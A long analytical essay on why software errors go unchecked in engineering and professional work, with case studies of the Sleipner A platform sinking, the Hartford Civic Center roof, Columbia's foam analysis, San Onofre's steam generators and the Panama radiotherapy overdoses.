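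The senior engineer later told the researcher that the two juniors had got stuck on how the equation worked and should have asked how the principle applied. If the lower roof was six storeys down, the senior engineer would leave out the snow drift, because any wind strong enough to carry snow over the edge would blow it further out. If the roof was one storey down, the engineer would include the drift. At three storeys, the answer was unclear. Even a program that followed the standard perfectly could not have determined whether to include the drift. The juniors got an explanation they could use on later roofs.

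Barner and colleagues also enrolled a team member in two university courses, where students worked through a snow-load procedure in groups. The students compared answers at every step and moved on without discussion if the answers matched. Since they were all following the same sheet, matching answers could rule out a slip by one student but not a mistake in the procedure.

Liability may not protect this kind of teaching. The STRUCTURE magazine opinion article *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* argues that decades of organising practice around compliance and liability have left young engineers fewer chances to develop judgment by taking direct responsibility for projects. An engineer who fears a lawsuit can try to understand the structure better or document that they followed every rule, and compliance is easier to show in court.

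Some structural engineers now want more automation, as long as they can see how it works. Otani, who leads technology at a structural firm, told STRUCTURE magazine (2021) that engineers "hate a black box" and love Excel because they can read the formulas. He wanted small, independent checks based on physics inside his firm's machine learning tools. Another interviewee, Bolduc, told STRUCTURE magazine (2022) that automating preliminary studies could help engineers develop the intuition that lets a senior person see that a beam is too small. MIT students had made a similar claim about GROWLTIGER, and nobody had tested either claim.

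### Who understood the tools in an investment bank

The car maker and the engineering firms differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) provides a closer comparison, because the four groups it covers all worked in the same investment bank. Anthony spent two years observing how they used software to analyse financial data and how they decided whether to trust the results. *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (Anthony, 2018) explains that the bankers had no physical tests or theory to check an output against.

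Some groups partitioned the work. Junior bankers assembled the data and ran the tools, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. In the other groups, the juniors who did this work also interpreted the results. Seniors interpreted them too and gave the juniors feedback on their reasoning and choices, an arrangement Anthony calls co-construction.

Juniors and seniors in the partitioned groups treated the algorithms in their tools as black boxes, while bankers in the co-construction groups knew the algorithms were there and understood how they could affect an analysis. Black-boxing limited the expertise juniors developed, which affected the groups' work and the juniors' careers.

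Splitting the work between junior and senior staff could let tool errors go unnoticed. For example, a tool might leave out every company with missing data before it calculates an average. A junior who only has to deliver the average has little reason to ask which companies it includes, and a senior who sees only the average may never learn that the tool dropped any. If the junior has to defend the figure, one of them is likely to ask why a well-known competitor is missing.

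In the partitioned groups, experienced senior bankers still reviewed every analysis to decide whether it was trustworthy. Anthony argues that people can do such a review without understanding the calculation. Senior bankers may notice a figure far outside their experience, but a plausible figure from an unsuitable algorithm would be much harder to catch.

Studying groups within one bank removes some alternative explanations, such as differences between employers, but the groups were not randomly assigned to their methods. Seniors who don't understand a tool are poorly placed to discuss a junior's choices in using it, so black-boxing could have led to partitioning as well as the other way round. A group's habits may also depend partly on who is in it. In another of her dissertation essays, Anthony found that when people left a group, the group changed how it used its technology.

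These findings are evidence that juniors failed to acquire a skill. The evidence is less clear for the seniors, who may once have understood such calculations and stopped following them, or may have worked their way up through partitioned groups themselves.

### Fire engineers and the people they had to convince

Fire engineers have to satisfy people outside their own firm. They use simulations to study how smoke will spread through a building and how people will get out. *In Case of Fire, Please Use the Elevator* (Dodgson, Gann and Salter, 2007) examines how fire engineers used these simulations to win agreement for radical designs, including ones in which people escape by elevator. It treats the simulation as a boundary object, something that groups with different expertise can all use when they work together. An architect, an insurer and a building official can watch the same simulated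 fire and argue about what it means for the design.

The engineers in this study compared their models with fire drills and real fires. One said that evidence from a fire "can challenge our ideas". The officials were in a weaker position, somewhat like IAC's managers, because they saw convincing results from models they hadn't built. But the officials had different incentives. A manager who accepted a simulation saved the cost of a test, whereas an official who approved an unsafe building gained nothing and might be held responsible.

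Officials can also ask engineers to check software results by a second method. A structural engineer from the New York firm Silman recalls in Architectural Record (2018) that in 1970 the firm asked the city's buildings department how it should file calculations from its new beam design program. The department suggested doing prototype calculations by hand and submitting them with the computer's results to show that the two matched. In the blog post *The Code Matrix Nobody Will Write*, the practitioner Wittasek mentions a more recent official who doesn't trust evacuation models and wants to see the escape times tabulated without them.

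Firms that have to check a program's results by a second method keep doing hand calculations. These also give an official who knows nothing about the program something to read. But if both methods use the same wrong assumption, such as too few people on a floor, the check won't reveal it.

Comparison with real events also has limits. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes emergency planners who worked with simulated crowds in which language models controlled each person. The planners first looked at a familiar event, the crowd leaving a stadium after a graduation ceremony, and the simulation matched what they had seen. This gave them what one called "baseline trust", and they then explored arrangements they had never tried, such as an exit behind the stage.

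The researchers present this as a way to make simulations useful where validation is difficult or impossible. It could also mislead people checking a model, because a model that reproduces an orderly departure may be badly wrong about a frightened crowd. Fire drills have the same weakness, since people in a drill usually know or suspect that there is no fire.

### Do these conditions explain the difference?

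The cases suggest that three conditions help workplaces keep checking their software: people can compare the output with something outside the tool, those who build the model also interpret its results, and somebody with the power to hold up the work wants to see evidence.

| Workplace | Comparison outside the tool | Who built and who interpreted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car maker, Michigan | Crash tests and wrecked vehicles | The same engineers, until the company split the job | Engineers kept checking, while managers questioned the need for tests |
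| Car maker, Bangalore | None at first | Modellers in India built, analysts in Michigan interpreted | Modellers had to guess which faults mattered |
| Bank, partitioned groups | No physical test | Juniors built, seniors interpreted | Reviews continued, but nobody understood the algorithms |
| Bank, co-construction groups | No physical test | Juniors did both, and seniors discussed their choices | Bankers understood how the algorithms could affect results |
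| Fire engineering | Drills and real fires | Engineers built, outsiders had to be convinced | Engineers kept comparing models with events |

Physical evidence cannot explain everything in the table. None of the bank's groups had any, yet some of them understood their tools. IAC's managers had crash tests available but wanted fewer of them. Physical evidence makes a good check possible, but someone still has to want the check and be able to pay for it.

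Division of labour is a more plausible cause, because it is the main difference Anthony found between groups in one company. The experience of the car maker IAC is consistent with this but adds little support, because when IAC split the simulation engineer's job, it also moved half of the work to people who had no vehicles to inspect and no direct contact with the designers. Any of these changes could have produced the bad models. Fire officials also show that people can check a model they didn't build, as long as they can insist on a second method.

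The third condition, that somebody powerful insists on checking, is the weakest explanation because it comes close to saying that checking survives where people check. It is informative only if we can identify the pressure separately, for example in a law that makes an engineer sign the design. Structural engineers face such laws and kept more manual steps than hardware engineers did, but the two occupations also differ in testing, pace and the complexity of what they design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the laws.

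Most of the engineering evidence also comes from overlapping teams. Diane Bailey co-wrote all the studies of IAC and of hardware engineers discussed here, so they do not independently confirm one another.

IAC could have provided a cleaner test of whether faulty meshes came from a lack of access to physical parts or from the way the job was divided. It gave the Bangalore engineers vehicles to take apart, and the division of work may have stayed the same. If so, a large drop in faulty meshes would have pointed to access as the cause, and otherwise the division of work would have been the more likely cause. Bailey and colleagues report the new facilities but don't count the faulty models before or after them.

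## Why did nobody catch the error that sank the Sleipner A platform?

The car maker's engineers could inspect a wrecked truck to find out what their model had left out, but the first full test of the Sleipner A platform was the operation that destroyed it. The platform's designers had internal reviews, a client with its own engineers, and an outside firm that read their documents. None of these checks caught that the software had put one force at about half its true value, although an engineer could have calculated that force by hand in a few minutes.

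### Eighteen minutes in the Gandsfjord

Sleipner A was going to produce North Sea gas for Statoil, Norway's state oil company. Norwegian Contractors was building the platform's concrete base in a fjord near Stavanger. The base was the firm's twelfth of this kind and, at 110 m high, a fairly small one. It consisted of 24 hollow concrete cells that kept it afloat, and four of them continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck. To fit the deck, the crew lets water into the base until it is almost submerged, floats the deck over the top, and pumps the water out so that the base rises and lifts the deck. During this operation the base sits about 20 m deeper than it will at sea, so this is when the water presses hardest on its walls.

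On 23 August 1991 the crew was lowering the base to prepare for this step, with 22 people on board. At 05:49 they heard a loud bang and then two smaller ones. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) describes fog in one of the drilling shafts and a roar like a waterfall. Water poured in at almost 1,000 tonnes a minute, faster than the pumps could remove it, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen*, an industrial heritage account. Everyone escaped. The base sank 18 minutes after the first bang, and its cells imploded on the way down. The total loss was about $700 million.

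Only rubble remained on the seabed, so investigators reconstructed the cause from witnesses' accounts, new calculations and full-scale tests of wall sections. Statoil and Norwegian Contractors each investigated, and both traced the leak to the tricells, the small triangular gaps where three round cells meet, like the gap between three touching coins. Sleipner A had 32 of them. Each had a hole in its roof, so it filled with seawater once the tops of the cells went under. The drilling shaft next to it was not full of water, so the wall between them had to hold back the seawater.

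The designers could not make every wall much thicker, because a base that is too heavy will not float or will become unstable when towed. They worked with low safety factors and fine tolerances, and specified the curved outer walls at 490 mm, where the designer of a structure on land might have rounded up to 500 mm.

### Half the force and twice the strength

For each part of a wall, the designers compared the force acting on it with the force it could withstand. On the tricell wall they got both figures wrong, and both errors made the wall look stronger than it was.

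The force came from a global analysis, a finite element model of the whole structure with about 23,000 elements. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) reconstructed this work from the companies' internal reports and interviews with the engineers. Sleipner A was the first of these bases that Norwegian Contractors analyzed itself, having previously only run studies. The firm budgeted half the time an outside group had quoted and finished two months late.

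Computer time was expensive, so the model could have only a few elements along each tricell wall. The team thinned the walls to save weight, then found that they were too long for their thickness. To shorten them, the team filled the sharp corners of each tricell with concrete, which a senior engineer remembered as a smart solution. This change reduced the number of elements along the wall from six to four. Some elements were also skewed, with corners 13 or 26 degrees away from a right angle.

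The model underestimated the shear force, which tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next and is greatest at the wall's ends. Statoil's investigators and SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that advised them, both found that the calculated shear forces were 47% below the correct values.

NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) shows how such an error can arise. In a small model with distorted elements like Sleipner's, the shear force calculated from the stresses was off by 48% at the point where the program calculates stress, and by 62% when the same value was used for the end of the wall. But the forces at the nodes gave exactly the right shear, even on the coarsest mesh. The program balances these forces against the loads when it solves its equations, but the stresses it derives afterwards need not balance. The Sleipner team used a different type of element, so the comparison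 is approximate. If their model behaved the same way, the correct shear force was available inside the program, but the designers relied on a figure derived from the stresses.

The wall's calculated strength came from a rule in the 1977 Norwegian concrete code that exaggerated how much compression along the concrete's length helps it resist shear. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, expressed the result as a head of water, the height of a column of water that would produce the same pressure. Olav Olsen, the engineering firm that designed the reinforcement, hired two of them to study the failure.

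| Head of water | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| About 65 m | The pressure at which the wall failed |
| 70 m | The pressure it had to carry safely |
| 105 m | The strength it needed, with a safety factor of 1.5 |
| 120 m | Its strength according to the design rule |

The 120 m figure presumably assumes the true forces, because if it used the software's forces, the underestimated shear alone would explain the gap between 120 m and 65 m, without any fault in the rule. The wall would therefore have narrowly passed the rule even after a perfect global analysis. Statoil's team also concluded that correct forces would not have produced a correct design, though for a different reason. The joint where the walls meet needed its own detailed analysis, and the designers had given it the same shear reinforcement as the walls.

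Designers usually strengthen concrete against shear with stirrups, thin steel bars that run through the thickness of a wall and tie its two faces together. The tricell walls had closely spaced stirrups in the bottom third, sparser ones around the middle, and none above that. The wall broke just above the last stirrups. Water pressure falls with height, so the part of the wall without stirrups was under the most pressure there. Longer steel bars crossed the corners of the tricell, but they did not reach far enough into the walls. Collins and colleagues calculated that the tricell could have resisted about another 20 m of water if the stirrups had continued upwards, or if the corner bars had been half a metre longer. Either change would probably have saved the base that morning, though without the intended safety margin.

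Two engineers at Olav Olsen recalled a proposal to put a minimum amount of steel at every level, whatever the software calculated. The project rejected it because the extra steel would have added cost and weight, and builders already struggled to fit the bars into the thin walls. Wackers adds that confidence in the software supported the decision. Nobody has calculated whether the proposed minimum would have been enough, but it would have given the wall some protection even if nobody found the error.

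### How the wall stayed off the list

The programs covered several thousand places on the structure under several hundred combinations of load, producing roughly a million results, too many for any team to check by hand. According to Collins and colleagues, the software identified the critical locations and loads, which the engineers could then check manually, but those locations did not include the ends of the tricell walls.

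A place is critical when the force on it comes close to its strength. With the true shear force, the tricell wall would have had a margin of about 14% under the faulty rule, since it had to withstand 105 m of water and the rule allowed 120 m. That margin is small enough that the wall might well have been listed as critical. With the shear force at 53% of its true value, the same rule would have put the wall's strength, by a rough estimate, at well over 200 m. The rule made a weak wall look adequate, and the global analysis, by understating the shear force, made it look so strong that nobody had a reason to examine it.

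The engineers used the software's own results to decide which places to check by hand. If the software overestimated a force, an engineer would check that place and find the design safer than it appeared, but if it underestimated a force, the place would be left off the list and nobody would look at it. The procedure was therefore much better at finding overestimates, which waste concrete, than underestimates, which can sink a platform. Every check that came out well would also have given the engineers another reason to trust the software.

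Even without a warning from the software, the designers had reason to examine the tricells. In the 1970s, while building the Statfjord A platform, Norwegian Contractors found cracks spreading from the tricell corners because the water inside was pushing the walls apart. On later platforms the firm changed the shape of the corners and added steel bars, bent like bicycle handlebars, to stop any cracks, and it regarded the problem as solved. On the Gullfaks platforms it also closed the tops of the tricells and fitted pipes so the crew could control the water pressure inside.

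Sleipner A was built without the closed tops or the bent bars. Wackers could not establish why the designers left the tops open, though doing so saved money. The first drawings included the bent bars, but Norwegian Contractors asked whether it could use straight bars with plates on their ends instead. These were easier to handle, and the firm had an unused batch in stock. Olav Olsen checked and approved the substitution. The engineers had considered each change, but the shear force calculated by the software made the corner seem much less dangerous than it was.

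The way the teams passed on their results made the problem harder to see. The printed report of the global analysis contained graphs for only a selection of places and loads. Much of the rest went to Olav Olsen as data files, which a second program used to calculate the reinforcement. Olav Olsen also saved money by producing fewer drawings. One drawing of a tricell showed every bar used at any height, and a separate list gave the number of bars at each level, with a zero where there were none. Someone who looked only at the drawing could therefore see bars that were not present at the level where the wall failed.

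### What the reviewers checked

Oil prices roughly halved in the winter of 1985–86, and Statoil wanted to cut the hours its own staff spent on design reviews. For Sleipner A, it gave Norwegian Contractors more of the responsibility for quality assurance. Norwegian Contractors wrote a manual based on a national standard, which SINTEF's later review found poorly suited to this kind of engineering work. Veritec, which had done the global analysis for recent platforms, became the independent reviewer, but it examined only the documents Statoil selected.

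In Wackers's reconstruction, Veritec reviewed documents and warned in its reports that long, narrow elements might make the results inaccurate. Norwegian Contractors took the warning seriously enough to have two consultants examine every distorted element in the model. The reconstruction does not support the claim, made in some retellings, that a second analysis with different software missed the error because its mesh was also too coarse.

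The consultants had some reason to be reassured. According to the team's handbook, elements with skew angles of up to 45 degrees generally gave good results, and the designers of an earlier platform, Gullfaks C, had used similar elements in the domes of its cells. The consultants still recommended corrections in several parts of the Sleipner A mesh, including the domes. After discussing the proposals, the team left the tricells unchanged because it thought the distortion there was harmless. The consultants and the team worked carefully, but they concentrated on whether the mesh was acceptable, when comparing the shear force with the water load would have answered the question directly.

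A second computer analysis might not have caught the error. NAFEMS produced an error of similar size in its own model because of the shape and number of the elements, so another program using the same mesh could easily have given a similar result. The team would then have had even less reason to doubt the first analysis. After the accident, SINTEF repeated the calculations with other software and found much higher shear forces. Its more careful modelling probably mattered more than the change of program.

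The same error had already gone undetected in Draugen, a platform Norwegian Contractors was building for Shell. On the day of the sinking, the firm's representatives visited Shell and, according to Draugen Industriminne, said that Sleipner A's tricells had probably been too weak and that the Draugen base contained the same mistake. Shell's manager for the base said he'd had "boundless confidence" in the firm until then. Shell paused the work and commissioned in-house and outside analyses, which after about three months agreed with Norwegian Contractors' full-scale tests.

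### The check that was missing

A horizontal strip of the tricell wall, 1 m high, acts like a beam that runs from one corner of the tricell to the next, with water pressing evenly along its length. Each end carries half the load, as with the 8 m beam in the earlier example, so the shear force at the end of the wall is the water pressure multiplied by half the clear span (the distance between the corners).

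NAFEMS's model approximates the real tricell, and its results correspond to a clear span of 5 m. At a head of 70 m, seawater exerts a pressure of about 700 kN per square metre. The load on a strip of wall 1 m high is therefore 700 × 5 = 3,500 kN, and the shear force at each end is 1,750 kN. If the software gave 53% of that, it reported about 930 kN. The reported forces at the two ends would then total only about 1,850 kN, leaving nearly half of the water load unaccounted for.

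The exact dimensions hardly matter, because a shear force of 930 kN would be right for a wall with a clear span of about 2.65 m, and nobody who had the drawings could have misjudged the span by that much. The stiffness of the corners does not matter either, since both ends are alike and must share the load equally.

A professor of marine engineering told Wackers that "any second year civil engineering student with a slide ruler" would have seen that the results could not be right. The professor is right about the arithmetic, but the student would still have had to choose this wall from thousands of places to check. The calculation also gives only the force on the wall, not its strength. An engineer who put the correct 1,750 kN into the code's rule would still have concluded that the wall was strong enough. Even so, finding that the global analysis was wrong by a factor of almost two would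 have alarmed any competent team, and the engineers would probably have rechecked the tricells in detail.

NAFEMS thinks the Sleipner engineers did not do this check. Statoil's team found that the engineers had made few independent evaluations of the global analysis and had sized the structure by computer without enough control over the separate steps.

Wackers argues that there was no error until the platform sank. No rule banned skewed elements, every choice had passed review, and investigators who knew the outcome could easily pick out the decisions that led to it. This is a fair defence of the mesh, though Wackers relies partly on a report the design team wrote in answer to accusations made during the liability dispute. The argument fails for the shear force, because the software's figure was wrong as soon as it was calculated. The engineers knew in 1988, as the investigators did in 1991,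 that the forces on a stationary wall have to balance, so nobody needed to know that the platform would sink to show that the figure was wrong.

### A replacement designed by hand

Statoil had contracts to deliver gas from October 1993, and the lost production was worth perhaps $1 million a day, so finding and correcting the faults in the programs would have taken too long. According to Collins and colleagues, the designers went back to the slide-rule-era methods engineers had used on the first platforms of this type about twenty years earlier. By the time the new computer results were ready, the designers had designed the whole base by hand and the builders had finished most of it.

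The new base received its deck on 29 April 1993, twenty months after the sinking. The original had taken about three years to design and build. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas*, Statoil first hoped a replacement would be producing gas by late 1994 or early 1995. In Wackers's slightly different account of the work, the new base largely followed the old design, with thicker walls and better corners, and the engineers used hand calculations to check a global analysis. Reusing the layout must explain some of the speed. But on either account, Norwegian engineers could still do the calculations that would have exposed the error.

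This makes deskilling a poor explanation for the loss. How the engineers found the cause also suggests that they still had the skill. Bernt Jakobsen, a senior engineer at Norwegian Contractors, recalled that the firm's investigators looked at the shape and details of the tricells. He recognised that the water was pulling the corners apart and that the corners needed special reinforcement. If Draugen Industriminne's account is right, others at the firm suspected the tricells within hours. But these engineers knew that something had failed, a much stronger hint than designers normally get. They might not have noticed the weakness if they had only been reviewing the drawings.

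Sleipner is not good evidence that software leaves engineers' skills intact. The hand methods were only about twenty years old, and engineers who had used them on the first platforms were still working. If a profession loses a skill mainly when its older members retire, an accident in 1991 came too early to show the loss.

The redesign also shows more about the industry's skills than about those of individual engineers. The original team included younger engineers who had learned finite element analysis at the technical university in Trondheim, and the published accounts do not identify who did the hand calculations for the new base. If it was mostly veterans, some of the younger engineers may never have learned to make such a check, and nobody tested the designers to find out. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Ivar, 1997), a SINTEF paper, called for renewed emphasis on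 basic structural mechanics in teaching, so at least one person close to the investigation saw education as part of the remedy.

The firms had people who could do the calculation by hand, but they did not do it for the wall that failed. Automation complacency explains part of this, particularly the decision to leave out the minimum steel. But the engineers still did hand calculations where the software indicated that the design was critical. It did not indicate this for the tricell wall, so better training in hand calculation would not have led them to check it.

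## What do other accidents show about unnoticed software errors?

The designers of Sleipner A saw no sign of trouble before the base broke, but in other accidents somebody did. An arena roof in Connecticut sagged twice as far as the computer had predicted. Engineers assessing damage to the space shuttle Columbia knew that nobody had tested their tool on debris so large. Cancer patients in Panama became unusually ill. At the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, one program produced a number that was defined differently from the input the next program required. Official investigators examined all four cases, and their findings don't always fit the usual story of engineers who trusted a computer too much.

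### A roof that sagged twice as far as predicted

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center was a 91 by 110 m space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars. It stood on four pylons, 25 m above the arena floor. Sean Brady, a forensic engineer writing for Engineers Ireland, says the designers persuaded the city to buy a structural analysis package for the job by promising to save half a million dollars on construction. The roof collapsed at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, after a heavy snowfall. About 5,000 people had watched a basketball game there a few hours earlier, but the building was empty by then.

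*Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) draws on the report of Lev Zetlin Associates, the firm the city's panel hired to find the cause of the collapse. The top bars of the frame were in compression, and a long, thin bar in compression can buckle, or suddenly bow sideways. The designers assumed that braces held each top bar every 4.57 m. On the outer bars, the braces prevented movement in one direction only, so the bars could bow in the other direction over their full 9.14 m length. In the textbook formula, the load that buckles a slender bar falls with the square of its free length, so doubling the length cuts that load to a quarter.

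The computer model could not reveal this because it contained only the main bars and applied the roof's weight only where they met, leaving out the smaller bars that were supposed to do the bracing. The investigators concluded that a fuller model would have shown the designers that the frame was unstable. They found the outer top bars overloaded by 852% on the east and west sides and by 213% on the north and south, and some inner ones by 72%. These figures presumably compare the load with what safe design allows, since a bar carrying nine times its actual strength would not have lasted five years. On the night of the collapse, the roof was carrying about half the load it should have been able to support.

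Many people saw that something was wrong. An inspection agency reported that parts of the frame were sagging too much while it was still on the ground. After jacks had lifted it onto the pylons, but before the roof deck was added, it sagged twice as much as predicted. According to Hoke (2020), the general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, the designers replied that their calculations contained simplifying assumptions and that such differences were to be expected. A subcontractor then found that the supports for the outside panels did not fit the distorted frame. The project manager told him to deal with it or take responsibility for the delay, so he cut some supports and remade others. The next year a citizen complained that the roof looked unsafe, and the designers reassured the city again.

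Their explanation fails a simple check that an engineer could have done without analysing the roof again. The frame weighed about 112 kg per square metre and the designers had allowed for 88 kg, which would account for about 28% more sag, not 100%. Leaving the smaller bars out of a model normally makes it more flexible than the real structure, so that simplification should have made the predicted sag too large.

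The case is close to automation bias, because the designers had measurements that contradicted the computer's results and trusted the results anyway. Brady suggests a motive. They had argued that the job needed this software, so doubting its results would have meant doubting the purchase. Hoke thinks they also knew too little to judge whether the program suited the roof. That may be true, but she infers it from their actions, not from any test of their knowledge. In 1970, engineers routinely calculated the buckling load of a single bar by hand. It was harder to notice that the braces worked in only one direction.

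Nobody outside the design firm was in a position to overrule it, so every warning ended up with the people who had made the mistake. The city did not require the independent review it usually demanded for such large projects. The architect recommended hiring a structural engineer to oversee construction, but the construction manager called this a waste of money and said he would inspect the work himself.

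Other investigators disagreed about how the roof failed. A second firm thought that the bars had twisted before they bowed, though it also blamed gross design errors. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld that held the scoreboard. The designers disputed the Zetlin report. The parties settled out of court six years later, so no judge decided between these explanations.

### Foam 400 times larger than the test pieces

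During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day, but the film didn't show whether it had damaged the wing. Over the weekend, a Boeing engineer used a program called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam would have cut into the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the formula it used:

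p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, and L, d and ρ are the foam's length, diameter and density. V is the speed at which the foam strikes the surface head-on, V₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and T are the tile's strength and density. Crater is simpler than the simulation tools discussed so far because its formula is a curve fitted to test results and does not model the tile itself.

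Those tests used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, while the analysts estimated the foam at 1,200 cubic inches, or about 20 litres. For pieces of the same shape, density and speed, the formula makes the depth of the hole proportional to the length of the piece. A piece with 400 times the volume is about 7.4 times as long, so the formula predicts a hole 7.4 times as deep. No test had shown that this holds for such large pieces. A hand calculation would have been easy, but it would not have revealed an error in the formula because it would have used the same one.

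Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers did not believe this prediction, because Crater had usually overestimated damage in tests and because it ignored a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam would have stopped at that layer. The Board says they had not validated this assumption by theory or experiment.

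Another formula covered the wing's leading edge, which was made of a carbon material instead of tiles. Engineers had fitted the formula to tests with ice in 1984. It predicted that debris would break through if it struck at more than 15 degrees, and on one possible path the foam would hit the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is lighter than ice, the engineers decided that it would not break through. In a briefing published by SpaceRef, the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Board, told reporters that there had been very little discussion of the leading edge.

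Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its seven crew. That July, investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam into a leading-edge panel at 237 metres per second, making a hole 400 mm across, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The Board concluded that the foam had critically damaged the leading edge, a finding reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

This was almost the reverse of automation bias. Both formulas gave alarming results, and experienced people used their judgment to explain them away. They did trust Crater in one respect. Because it had overestimated the damage from small pieces, they assumed it would also overestimate the damage from a large one.

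The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before. He had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam but did not consult the more experienced Boeing engineers in California, who had just handed over responsibility for the work. The Board criticises this, but even an expert could not have used the formula to determine where the foam had hit. The engineers knew the point of impact was the main uncertainty, and they wanted military cameras to photograph the wing in orbit.

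NASA staff made three separate requests for such pictures, and the Board counts eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. A manager phoned the Department of Defense, whose representative began looking for suitable cameras, but the head of the mission management team had the effort stopped. When the engineers presented their results on 24 January, they stressed that the foam was far larger than the test pieces, but concluded that their analysis showed no threat to the flight. A manager passed on that conclusion in a short verbal summary, mentioning a lot of uncertainty, and nobody at the management meeting asked a technical question. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

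The best explanation is therefore that the engineers knew what evidence they needed for the check but lacked the authority to get it. The Board says managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe before anyone would get the pictures that might show it. The engineers also weakened their case by sending their request through an unusual channel, which made it look less urgent.

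### A velocity with two meanings

A steam generator in a nuclear plant contains thousands of thin tubes. Hot water from the reactor flows through them and boils the water outside. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries designed new steam generators for the two reactors at San Onofre. One reactor, Unit 3, had run with its new generators for about a year when a tube leaked in January 2012. Inspectors then found unexpected wear in both units. Some 386 tubes had lost more than 35% of their thickness, according to World Nuclear News' *Vendor singled out by SONGS findings*. The plant had to plug those tubes, and it plugged hundreds more as a precaution. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2012), blamed a combination of faulty computer modelling and manufacturing issues.

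Mitsubishi had used one program, FIT-III, to calculate how fast the steam and water would flow between the tubes, and another, FIVATS, to calculate how much the tubes would vibrate. The same flow moves twice as fast through a gap half as wide. FIT-III gave the speed in the wide gaps, but FIVATS needed the speed in the narrow ones. In a letter to Mitsubishi, the NRC found that the company had never converted one to the other. The vibration analysis therefore used speeds that were too low, and faster flow makes tubes vibrate more.

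Both programs could have been free of bugs, and testing either one alone might have shown nothing wrong. The mistake was in how data passed between them, and this was also a handoff between two parts of the company, a design section and a research centre. Structural engineers who moved data between programs by hand had a reason to look at the numbers, but a number can look reasonable even when it is for the wrong gap. To catch this error, someone had to know how velocity was defined in both programs.

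Mitsubishi's designers had no physical warning before the plant started up, such as a sagging roof or a sick patient. The only sign was the mismatch between the two programs, and the NRC (2013) concluded that there had been opportunities to find it during the design. According to the letter, the company did not verify the output of one program and the input of the other against its own design requirements. This suggests that the designers did not do a check they could have done. But if the people working with each program did not know how the others defined the velocity, they also lacked the information they needed.

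The wrong velocity can't explain all of the damage, because NRC inspectors also found that changes in manufacturing had reduced the contact forces inside the steam generators. The safety consequences were much smaller than in the other cases. The NRC gave the modelling error a preliminary rating of low to moderate significance for Unit 3 and rated it very low for Unit 2, but the owner never restarted either reactor.

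### Treatment times that doubled

The National Oncology Institute in Panama treated cancer patients with a beam of gamma rays. Its treatment planning software calculated how long each patient had to stay in the beam to receive the prescribed dose. Staff put metal blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue, and entered the shape of each block by tracing its outline. The software accepted no more than four blocks when drawing a map of the dose.

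An oncologist wanted dose maps for treatments with five blocks. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they found what looked like a better method. They entered all the blocks as if they were one, tracing a loop along the inner edges and then another along the outer edges. The calculated treatment time was about right if the loops ran in opposite directions, but roughly double the correct time if they ran in the same direction.

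The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team of experts, who reproduced the error. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) reports that, when the loops were traced in the same direction, the program calculated only half the correct dose at a depth of 10 cm and so doubled the treatment time. Even one small corner block, which should hardly have affected the middle of the beam, produced the error when the team traced it this way. The program gave no warning, and its diagram of the blocks looked the same as for a correct entry. The manual did not clearly explain how to trace the blocks, so it would be unfair to blame only the users.

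The hospital used the new method for 28 patients. Eight had died by the time the team arrived in late May 2001, and the team attributed at least five of those deaths to radiation, with varying certainty.

Two physicists signed every patient's chart to confirm that they had copied the numbers correctly from the program, but they did not check whether the treatment time was right. An outside audit in February 2001, while the overdoses were still happening, included a test of the program with one block, and the result was within 2.1% of the measured dose. Nobody had told the auditors about the new method, and the hospital had no written procedures describing it.

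The first warning was the length of the treatments. Similar patients usually needed about 0.6 minutes for each beam from the front or back, but many of the 28 received 1.0 to 1.5 minutes. The machine's operators apparently did not notice. They were treating 70 to 80 patients a day, often in the evening with no doctor or physicist present. The second warning came in November 2000, when the oncologists saw that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans.

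The physicists looked through the charts and found nothing, because their usual review assumed the calculated times were correct. More patients fell ill in December. The physicists began another search in February and found the problem in March, then confirmed it by measuring the dose in a tank of water.

The staff's behavior before November is a clear case of automation complacency, since they assumed the program's times were correct and did not check them. After November they were looking for an error, but in the wrong place. The heavy workload may have made both failures more likely. Deskilling is harder to establish. The hospital's physicists had the skill to check the program in 1993, when they compared it with manual calculations at installation. The IAEA team does not report testing whether the physicists could still do the calculation in 2000. Physicists from the Pan American Health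 Organization did it by hand in April 2001 and confirmed the overdoses.

### What was missing?

| Case | Faulty output | Warning sign and who could see it | Why the error passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | Stable roof with half the real sag | Sag and badly fitting panels: inspectors, a subcontractor, a citizen, the designers | Automation bias, with no outside reviewer |
| Columbia | Damage estimate for foam 400 times larger than the test pieces | Size of the foam: the engineers and some managers | Engineers could not get pictures of the wing |
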